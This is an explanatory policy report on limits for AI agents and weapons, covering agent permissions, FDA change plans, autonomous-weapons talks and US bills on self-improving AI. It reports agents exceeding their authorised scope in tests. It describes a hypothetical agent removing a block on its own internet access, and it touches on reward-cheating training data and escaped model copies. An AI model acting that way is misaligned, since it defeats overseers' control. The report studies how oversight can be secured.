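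Amazon has a point that such failures don't require AI. Two months earlier it had a more serious, 15-hour outage, which it blamed on a bug in its automation software. But the distinction between user error and AI error matters little for designing limits, because a good limit should hold even when a user chooses the wrong settings and the agent then makes a bad decision. Here, both errors apparently depended on the same permissions. Peer review adds another person who might notice a dangerous change, but removing the right to delete a live environment would stop the deletion even if that person approved it. Amazon mentions "numerous safeguards" in its statement but names only peer review, so outsiders can't tell whether it also narrowed the role's permissions.

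The service came back, so the damage was technically reversible, but the hours without it were lost. A customer who waits half a day to study a bill loses little. The same outage in a hospital's medication system would have been much more serious.

### When agents leave their authorised scope

In July 2026, AI agents went beyond their authorised scope during tests. This is a problem for every rule that relies on a declared limit. China's Opinions, for example, state that an agent may never exceed the user's authorisation. This rule defines what the agent should do, helps to establish who is responsible afterwards, and gives monitoring software a standard to compare the agent's behaviour with, but it doesn't prevent the agent from exceeding its authorisation.

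Regulators shouldn't accept a written scope as proof that an operation is bounded. They would learn more by having the operator attempt a forbidden action and checking whether the system blocks it. A hundred earlier tests in which an agent stayed within its instructions don't show that a barrier exists, because the agent may never have attempted a forbidden action.

Tests need the same scrutiny, because developers use them to see how an agent behaves before it can do damage, and that works only if the test environment is closed. In Ghanem's framework, an agent may generate and run attacks on its own only against an isolated copy of a system, with outgoing network traffic blocked and someone able to halt the agent. Attacks on live systems need explicit, time-limited approval for each target.

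### An envelope of approved actions

Some defensive actions are too urgent for a person to approve each one, for example when criminals are trying thousands of stolen passwords a minute or a computer is sending a company's data to a stranger. Ghanem's solution is an "action envelope". An accountable person approves a class of actions in advance and sets its limits. The system may act within those limits by itself, but someone watches it, can stop it, and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. It may not take any other action without approval, even when there is no time to get it.

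An action qualifies for the envelope if the organisation can reverse it within a time it can tolerate. Ghanem also considers how severe an error would be, whether there is time for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. Reversibility is the most important of the five criteria because it allows the organisation to recover from an error.

Applied to computer security, the criteria lead to different answers for actions in the same department:

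- The system may sort and rank security alerts without supervision, since this changes nothing else.
- It may block a suspicious internet address within the envelope, if the block expires automatically.
- It may disconnect a live computer within the envelope only if automatic restoration exists and somebody has tested it. Otherwise a person must approve.
- A person must approve any change to the code that controls logins or encryption, and must form a view before seeing the model's recommendation.

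The framework is inconsistent about whether an action must be reversible. Its definition limits the envelope to reversible actions, but its detailed rule, read literally, also allows an urgent, irreversible action if a good independent check exists. The definition is the safer guide, because a check reduces the number of errors but can't recover the losses from those it misses.

The organisation also decides for itself what counts as a "low" or "high" risk. Ghanem wants the accountable person to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models, which helps, but that person may still work for a company that saves money by widening the envelope.

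### Medical devices that change after approval

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices normally need new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which developers may want to retrain whenever they have better data. Since December 2022, a statute has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make them without a new application each time.

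The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is non-binding guidance on what such a plan should contain. The current edition (2025) keeps the same three parts. Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs and wants to retrain it for new camera models.

1. **The description of modifications** lists the planned changes. Here it would name the type of camera and the performance that the retrained software should achieve.
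2. **The modification protocol** sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The company has to fix the pass mark in advance and test with images that the software has never seen.
3. **The impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks. Retraining might improve the average result but make the software worse for patients with darker skin, for instance, and the company would explain how its tests would detect this.

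If the retrained software misses the pass mark, the plan no longer covers the change, and releasing it anyway would probably require a new application. The guidance may be non-binding, but the FDA can seize devices or seek an injunction when a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan.

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changes include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a company couldn't use a plan to turn skin cancer software into a tool for diagnosing eye disease. The plan should state how often updates will happen and whether all devices will receive the same updates or some will adapt to a particular hospital. The FDA will also consider updates that the software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set "guardrails" that define how far these may go.

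The plan also has to deal with changes that are harmless individually but harmful together. In a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained that the impact assessment should cover each modification and the collective impact of all of them. Changing the plan itself will generally require a new application, so a manufacturer can't extend its own permission. Ghanem's rule that only people may change the envelope has the same purpose, but leaves the decision inside the organisation.

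Change control plans limit what a manufacturer may do and make errors less likely before an update reaches patients, but they do much less to make the harm from an error reversible. The company may be able to reinstall last month's version in an afternoon, but a patient whose melanoma the new version missed has lost a month of treatment. This is a good reason to require more testing before an update than an online shop would need before changing how its agent recommends chairs.

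The system would be hard to copy for general-purpose agents. A skin cancer detector has one intended use, and its manufacturer can test a planned change against cases with known diagnoses. An office agent may book a train and then negotiate with a supplier, and no provider could list all its tasks in advance. But a provider could list the tools the agent can use, the permissions each tool needs, and the tests the agent must pass before the provider adds a tool or permission.

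## How much human judgement must govern the use of force?

Nobody can reverse a lethal strike, so people have to control a weapon before or during the attack. Governments have argued at the United Nations since 2014 about how much control people should have and whether a person must approve each strike.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. It compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a remote operator chooses the target, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all.

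### How "meaningful human control" lost its adjective

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and called for such control over every individual attack. The group chose "meaningful" to exclude cases such as a soldier who presses the fire button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the weapon is about to hit. Like the manager in the earlier example who confirmed 60 dismissals in an hour, the soldier has little control over the decision.

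The debate reached the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014. This 1980 treaty has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The phrase changed with it:

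- In mid-2024 the wording under discussion was "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement".
- By November 2024 it was "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and the draft prohibited weapons that operate without it, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.
- In December 2025 the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but no longer prohibited weapons that lacked it.
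- In September 2026 the experts settled on "control and human judgment".

Some of these changes weakened the text. Article 36 (2024) had welcomed a passage that extended the definition to weapons needing "only nominal human input after activation", because it closed an obvious loophole. That passage is missing from GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Another change removed the prohibition. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the draft required states to ensure human control without making clear that weapons without such control are forbidden.

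Delegations fought over the seemingly trivial change of word order in 2026. Israel argued that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggests that someone must supervise the weapon continuously. Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" in front of it could describe a machine controlling itself. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September session.

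The debate reflects a disagreement about what human control is for. Israel regards it as one possible way to comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. On that view, a weapon that complied without human control would be acceptable. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, fears that the focus on compliance obscures the broader importance of human control over force. If morality requires people to make decisions about killing, greater accuracy doesn't make a weapon without human control acceptable.

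### The Red Cross approach

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with humanitarian law, has proposed banning some autonomous weapons and limiting others. It would ban those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of the rest, and require that a person be able to supervise them and intervene. Many states also support combining bans with limits.

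The ban on targeting people is the more controversial of the two. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A tank remains a military object from one minute to the next, but a soldier becomes protected as soon as he clearly surrenders, and a sensor that recognises his rifle may not recognise his surrender. The ICRC also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire these weapons.

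For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to restrict targets to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may no longer be one by the time the weapon arrives.

The limits answer in advance some of the questions that a person approving every shot would otherwise have to ask:

| Limit | Question for a person approving each shot | How the limit deals with it |
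|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Is this a lawful target? | The weapon may attack only things that are military by nature |
| Area | Who else could be hit? | The commander checks a defined area before activation |
| Duration | Is the information still correct? | The weapon stops before the commander's assessment goes out of date |
| Number of strikes | Is another attack justified? | The weapon stops after a set number until a person authorises more |
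| Deactivation | Can we call it off? | A person can switch it off, or it disables itself |

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy air-defence radars in a valley where her scouts have just found no civilians. She allows it to search 20 square kilometres for half an hour and strike at most twice. She doesn't approve the individual strikes, but she can reasonably judge what they might hit. If she let the drone search for three days, refugees could enter the valley on the second day, and the drone would still be operating on her original assessment.

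The limits have to work together. A short flight over a crowded city may put civilians at more risk than a long one over open sea. Attacking a correctly identified radar might still be unlawful if, for example, it stands beside a hospital. The commander has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which can't be determined from a target profile. If she doesn't know what is near the possible targets, she has to reduce the area until she does, or keep the drone on the ground.

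The ICRC told the September meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which doesn't necessarily mean controlling the weapon directly. The ICRC can therefore accept strikes that nobody individually approves. It doesn't propose a maximum area or duration, because a limit suitable for a ship in mid-ocean would be reckless near a village. This gives commanders useful flexibility, but they could abuse it by setting limits so wide that they hardly restrict anything.

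### What the United States requires

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, is the US Department of Defense's internal policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 edition requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each engagement, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

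People can therefore exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon. The directive shares some of the ICRC's limits. Weapons must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator for more input. They must also pass realistic tests. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

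The directive differs most from the ICRC's approach in that it bans no category of autonomous weapon. A weapon that targets people could pass the review if it met the legal, testing and design requirements. The directive is only a policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. But its two-stage review requires named officials to examine a particular weapon before soldiers receive it, which the diplomatic texts only encourage.

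"Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", and it allows very little human involvement where officials consider that sufficient. In Geneva, the United States similarly sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, even in a non-binding text, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The United States prefers national guidelines to a treaty.

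### The text of September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. It describes the elements of a possible international instrument but is not itself binding. It defines the weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that can't comply.

The definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. Before the adoption, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair explained how the definition applies when people have selected the targets. If soldiers choose a particular formation of tanks, they have determined the group of targets themselves, and a weapon that attacks that group apparently falls outside the definition. If they tell the weapon to attack any tank it finds, they have chosen only a category, and the weapon is autonomous even though a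 person entered "tank" in the target profile.

The December 2025 draft also partly fixed an earlier weakness in the definition. Article 36 (2025) had warned that "an integrated combination" of components could be read as a single physical unit, which would exclude a weapon whose sensors, software and missiles are in different places. The draft said "functionally integrated", which makes it easier to include such systems.

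However, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions in the last week. The final version of the text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Without traceability, investigators may be unable to tell whether an unlawful strike resulted from the commander's order, a faulty sensor or a change in the software.

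The chair also removed a paragraph on the manufacture and acquisition of weapons that can't be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript of his presentation, he did so because "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. United Nations records show that Chile, Cuba and New Zealand were among those who regretted its removal.

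States and the ICRC interpret even the remaining text differently. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require constant human control. Canada said during the negotiations that the listed measures, such as limits on duration and area, are not cumulative obligations, and Israel called them tools for use where appropriate. The ICRC insisted that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, though the details vary from case to case.

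### The November review conference

On 21 November 2026, the CCW's review conference agreed to continue talks for another two years. The expert group may develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

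Most states wanted binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported having such rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

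Their reasons and tactics differed. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage, quotes diplomats who accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a compromise.

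The positions of the larger European states are less clear. Antena 3 counts European and NATO countries among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but also lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a new binding law. They may be willing to discuss a protocol but prefer a non-binding agreement, though the report doesn't explain the apparent discrepancy. China welcomed the September text and, according to the same report, was open to a protocol.

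The two extra years give states time to decide whether the limits are obligations, a question the September text left open, but they don't guarantee a treaty.

### Nuclear launch

Limits on area and duration can't replace human approval for nuclear weapons, because a single wrong launch could kill millions and start a war. Governments have therefore been more willing to insist that a person make the decision to use them. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without inspections or penalties, and it didn't define "human control".

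US law deals with a slightly different step, carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, passed in December 2024, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" at this step. People must therefore take part in executing the order as well as in giving it. The provision also mentions validating communications from command authorities. As a statement of policy, it guides the armed forces but carries no specific penalty.

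Neither text prevents AI from influencing what the president sees. A president who has a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles depends on the systems that detected them. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Biden administration policy statement, went further and also promised a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision.

A promise of human control over launch is incomplete unless people also check warnings of an attack. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. The decision to launch wasn't his. If software had passed the warning straight to the leadership, a human would still have made the final decision, but with worse information.

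### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US defence department and the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed about who should set such limits. The department wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It defined the latter as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets.

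Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February statement that current AI models are not reliable enough to use in them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, and said the company had offered to work with the department on research to make them more reliable. He supported partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine.

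The department replied that it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces carry out lawful operations. It was concerned that commanders can't plan around software whose supplier might object to a particular use, and that voters can't remove a company's executives. When Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

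Neither side said it wanted Claude to choose targets without human involvement at that time, so they were closer on present practice than the conflict suggests. But "all lawful purposes" would have covered future uses as well. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons that pass its review, so Anthropic's exception was stricter than the department's policy. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a policy the department can rewrite is weak protection, and the department could just as reasonably argue that a contract with one supplier is a poor way to set a national rule, especially when a competitor might accept the work without the restriction.

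A statute could address both concerns, because it would bind every supplier and Congress would have to change it openly. It would still need to define human involvement, because the department could otherwise satisfy a ban on weapons "without human involvement" by having someone activate the weapon at the start of the day.

### Is approval possible at missile speed?

In September, Singapore objected on practical grounds to wording under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because it seemed to require constant control. Incoming missiles may leave an air-defence crew only seconds, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

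Norway replied that the wording did not require this. If changed circumstances legally require a new judgement, someone must be able to apply it to the system at that moment. Nobody needs to approve each interception by an air-defence system. The crew can decide beforehand which area to protect, what to shoot at and for how long, and switch the system off when civilian aircraft approach.

Missile defence is also an unusually easy case for the ICRC's limits, because the targets are military objects, the system protects a known place, and the engagement is short. For similar reasons, Directive 3000.09 exempts certain operator-supervised systems from senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against urgent attacks and select only equipment as targets. An exception for missile defence is therefore a poor argument for letting a drone hunt soldiers across a province for a week, when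 there may be plenty of time to consult someone.

Even missile defence isn't safe with these limits in place. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft over Kuwait, killing both crew members, after the system classified it as an enemy missile. A rule that permits only missiles as targets doesn't help when the system misclassifies an aircraft as one. Human approval may not help either if the approver sees only the same wrong classification. Safe air corridors, working identification signals and strict rules about when to switch on automatic fire would probably do more to prevent such accidents than giving an operator five seconds to confirm an attack.

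Pakistan identified a weakness in relying on decisions made before a weapon is activated. Under one draft, people would exercise control "provided they determine" that an attack will comply with the law. Pakistan feared that a state could make this determination in good faith and then have no way to constrain what the weapon did. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A careful commander who cannot recall a drone has care without capacity, which may be enough for a two-minute interception but not for a two-day patrol.

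### Is "meaningful" too vague to verify?

An inspector can't measure "meaningful" with an instrument, and two armies could use the word for very different practices. Human Rights Watch replied in January 2026 that the content of human control matters more than the term. Norway made a similar point in September. It said that the phrase "human judgment and control" gives intuitive guidance, and that states could work out together what it does and does not mean. (Philosophers have proposed conditions for meaningful control, which a later section turns into measurements.)

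The law of war contains other vague standards. Commanders must avoid "excessive" harm to civilians and take "constant care" to spare them, and no treaty quantifies either duty. Courts and military lawyers apply these standards to particular cases. They could do the same with a standard of human control, although states have had decades to argue over the older terms.

The limits are concrete. An inspector could check whether a drone stopped after 30 minutes, stayed inside its area and kept to its limit of two strikes, but can't test whether control was meaningful in general. This is why a small change in the draft mattered so much in September. The chair had removed the limit on the number of engagements because the broader term "scale" arguably covered it. But a state can defend almost any "scale" as appropriate, which makes it harder to check than a count of strikes. Norway, Nigeria and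 the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored.

Getting the evidence is the harder problem. Armies rarely show their software or logs to outsiders, and Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. Two drones may look identical even if only one needs an operator's approval, and a software update could quickly remove that requirement. Inspectors can't see from outside what the software permits, whereas under older arms-control treaties they could count missiles in a silo.

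Verification would therefore have to start inside each army, with tests before deployment and records of who set which limits. After a suspicious strike, a state could examine these records and share them with investigators if it chose to. Traceability would have supported such a system. By deleting it from the September text, the experts made the vagueness objection harder to answer.

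## How could a ban on self-improving AI leave human-directed research lawful?

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Under one of these red lines, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". They intended this to cover new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies.

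New systems matter more than copies for such a ban, because today's models rarely rewrite themselves. Usually one model helps engineers build the next. This becomes recursive self-improvement when the next model helps build its own successor, with little or no human work in between.

Legislators could borrow the test in the Beijing statement, which is not itself law. The test requires human assistance as well as approval, so signing off on a change would not be enough. The scientists didn't specify how much help a person must give, or what that person must understand about the change. This omission mattered less in 2024, when engineers still wrote nearly all the code themselves.

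### What AI already does in the laboratory

To build a model, engineers write training code, collect or generate data, try out ideas on small models, start the main training run, and then adjust and test the result. AI now helps with much of this work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A law that forbade AI to help build its successor would force Anthropic to stop most of its programming, while a law that forbade only AI that builds its successor with no human involvement might not require the company to change anything yet.

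AI laboratories have begun to measure what lies between these extremes. Anthropic grades its AI research and development by level of automation. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put 26% of this work at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February.

OpenAI describes the AI's role in research instead of giving a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

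Both companies reported these results about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The terms are also too loose for a statute. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research under human supervision, so a ban on AI-led research would stop about a quarter of the company's research, while a ban on unsupervised research might stop none of that quarter. "Human direction" at OpenAI could mean only that someone chose a question and read the answer days later. In practice it seems to involve more, since Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

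METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. The estimate does not show who makes the decisions, because a laboratory could reach that speed whether its engineers examine every change or hardly any.

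### Four bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed four different responses in 2026.

| Bill | Main rule | Research it leaves free | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Control Over AI Act | Bans self-improving models until an agency approves | Unclear without a published text | Announced 28 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits; pauses work on large models | Work on smaller models without those traits | In committee |
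| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Makes a federal body track and test AI's ability to do AI research | All of it | Introduced, apparently in August |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Makes developers able to slow or shut down powerful systems | All of it, unless the government orders a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced 23 July |

None of the four bills is law. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

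### Khanna's ban

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would outlaw models that recursively improve themselves, or that alter their core goals, containment or shutdown controls "on their own", until the government has safeguards in place and a new agency gives its approval. This description comes from a summary that Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, gave CNBC before introducing the bill, as relayed by Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

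The reported summary does not define recursive self-improvement, and it does not exempt changes that a person decided on or changes that are limited, documented or reversible. The full text may include a definition or some of these exemptions, but nobody outside Khanna's circle seems to have published it. Human-directed research could still become lawful through a licence, because the agency would license the training of frontier models (the most capable ones). Independent auditors inside each frontier laboratory would report to the agency.

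The press accounts differ in ways that would matter in court. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes the target as AI capable of improving itself *and* modifying its objectives without human input. Under that wording, a model that improves itself but keeps its objectives might not be banned, whereas under Stan's "or" it would be. "Capable of" also suggests that a laboratory could break the law by having such a model, even if it never let the model improve itself. Khanna will have to choose between these wordings, but they are journalists' paraphrases and so are poor evidence of what he intends.

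The phrase "on their own" would do the most to protect human-directed research, but only if it applies to self-improvement as well as to changes in objectives and controls. The reported sentence can be read either way.

Khanna's own explanation is narrower. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that, in a September television interview, he described recursive self-improvement as AI "that isn't being trained anymore by human beings" and said nobody can build this yet. A statute that adopted his description would leave every laboratory's current research lawful.

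### The Sanders–Casar ban

Khanna was speaking in support of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Its sponsors take a different view of today's models. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, states that models can already "automate research to build smarter AI."

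Casar told reporters that the bill targets AI models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The text that Reason quotes is much broader. It mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it, and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

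That phrase doesn't mention human input. Like the EU's class of models with "high impact capabilities", it depends on what a system can do, but it leads to a ban instead of extra duties. An engineer who made every research decision herself would still be using a forbidden system, and a hospital that used the same model to summarise medical papers would possess one.

The bill's temporary pause depends even less on who directs the work. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. Read literally, this would also stop an engineer from retraining a model by hand to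 remove a dangerous behaviour. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that after the pause, developers of advanced models would need government authorisation.

For large models, the Sanders–Casar bill doesn't distinguish human-directed research from other research during the pause. Someone who believes any further progress is dangerous may consider this a strength.

The sponsors have already narrowed one definition. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counted a system as superintelligent if it could match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The version introduced on 23 September raises the threshold to exceeding human performance across most domains, with a separate test for systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors could also narrow the research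 characteristic by adding "without human input", a phrase Casar used with reporters. Whether human-directed research remained lawful would then depend on what counts as input.

### Bills that ban no research

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, note that the government doesn't know how much of this research AI does. Their bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to track how well AI systems develop later models by themselves. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, federal tests before a model's release would have to cover this ability. Evaluators could also request a developer's internal figures, including estimates of work completed without human review.

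The AI Kill Switch Act, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals with what happens once a dangerous system exists. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that companies would also have to report incidents.

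A developer could satisfy both bills while a model designed its successor without any human help. Shutdown also has a limited reach. It stops the copies that the developer controls, but not a copy that someone has stolen or that has escaped to another company's computers. (A later section covers how inspectors can test it.)

### Five activities

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company works with an agent that runs on the company's newest model. During one week, five things happen:

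1. The agent completes lines of code while she types.
2. An ordinary search program tries 500 combinations of training settings for a small model, and stops when it has spent $2,000 on computing.
3. The agent designs and runs 40 experiments on small models overnight. She reads the results at nine o'clock and decides which ideas to adopt.
4. The agent writes 40,000 exercises on which its successor will train.
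5. The agent removes a block on its own internet access because the block is slowing it down.

The table gives the most likely reading of each text. The Khanna column is based on the press summary and on the assumption that "on their own" also applies to self-improvement.

| Activity | Beijing statement | Khanna's summary | Sanders–Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Allowed: she approves and helps | Probably allowed | Depends on the model's abilities, not on this use |
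| Parameter search | Allowed: she sets the task and the budget | Probably allowed | Unclear: it automates one part of research |
| Overnight experiments | Allowed if she decides what enters the next model | Probably allowed | Model probably forbidden |
| Training exercises | Doubtful if she only signs | Unclear | Model probably forbidden |
| Own safety limits | Unclear: it may not count as "improvement" | Forbidden | Possibly forbidden, under another trait |

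The monitoring and kill switch bills would forbid none of these. Under the monitoring bill, evaluators could ask how much of the experiments and exercises anyone had reviewed. The kill switch bill would be relevant only if the agent's change to its own limits also affected the company's ability to shut it down.

The activities fall into yet another grouping under the companies' own measures. The experiments and the exercises could both be work for OpenAI's "intern", if each were a well-defined task of a few days. Whether Anthropic would count them as led by Claude presumably depends on how much of the plan came from the engineer. Code completion is too small a task for either label. Removing an internet block isn't research, so a company could report a very low level of automation even while its agents were removing such blocks.

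The parameter search shows how a broad definition can cover old, harmless methods. Programs have been testing training settings for many years, and this one has a spending limit and no goals or judgement. Yet it automates some AI research. The quoted wording of the Sanders–Casar bill doesn't establish whether a system must automate all or only part of the process, though a court would probably resist reading it broadly enough to cover a simple search.

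In the overnight experiments, the engineer decides at nine o'clock which of the agent's 40 ideas to adopt. Until then, the agent has changed only small test models that she can delete. If she rejects every idea, the next model will be the same as if the experiments had never run. A rule requiring a person to approve any change before it is adopted would therefore permit the overnight work. It would need a separate limit on what the agent can access overnight, because the July scope breaches described earlier also began in tests.

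The training exercises are harder to check. The engineer may approve the training run, but she can't read 40,000 exercises. Suppose 40 of them, or one in a thousand, reward a model for cheating. If she reads 200 at random, she has about an 18% chance of finding at least one. For a 90% chance, she would have to read more than 2,200. Automated checks can help, but if the agent's own model performs them, it may miss its own mistakes, which is the problem Ghanem tries to measure. The engineer has given explicit approval in the sense of the Beijing statement, and perhaps assistance as well, without knowing much about what the successor will learn.

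An agent that changes its own safety limits is the easiest case to ban. A company hardly needs an agent that can do this without a person, so a ban would be little burden. Khanna's summary has the best provision for this case, and it would also restrict approval by staff. Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, so an engineer's approval wouldn't protect the company. The summary doesn't specify whether "disable" includes loosening a safeguard that blocks legitimate work.

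### The case for a ban

The main argument for a ban is that self-improvement could become too fast for anyone to correct. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what might happen once AI can do all the research that improves AI software. Better software would make the automated researchers more productive, but each new improvement would take more work because the easy ones come first. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

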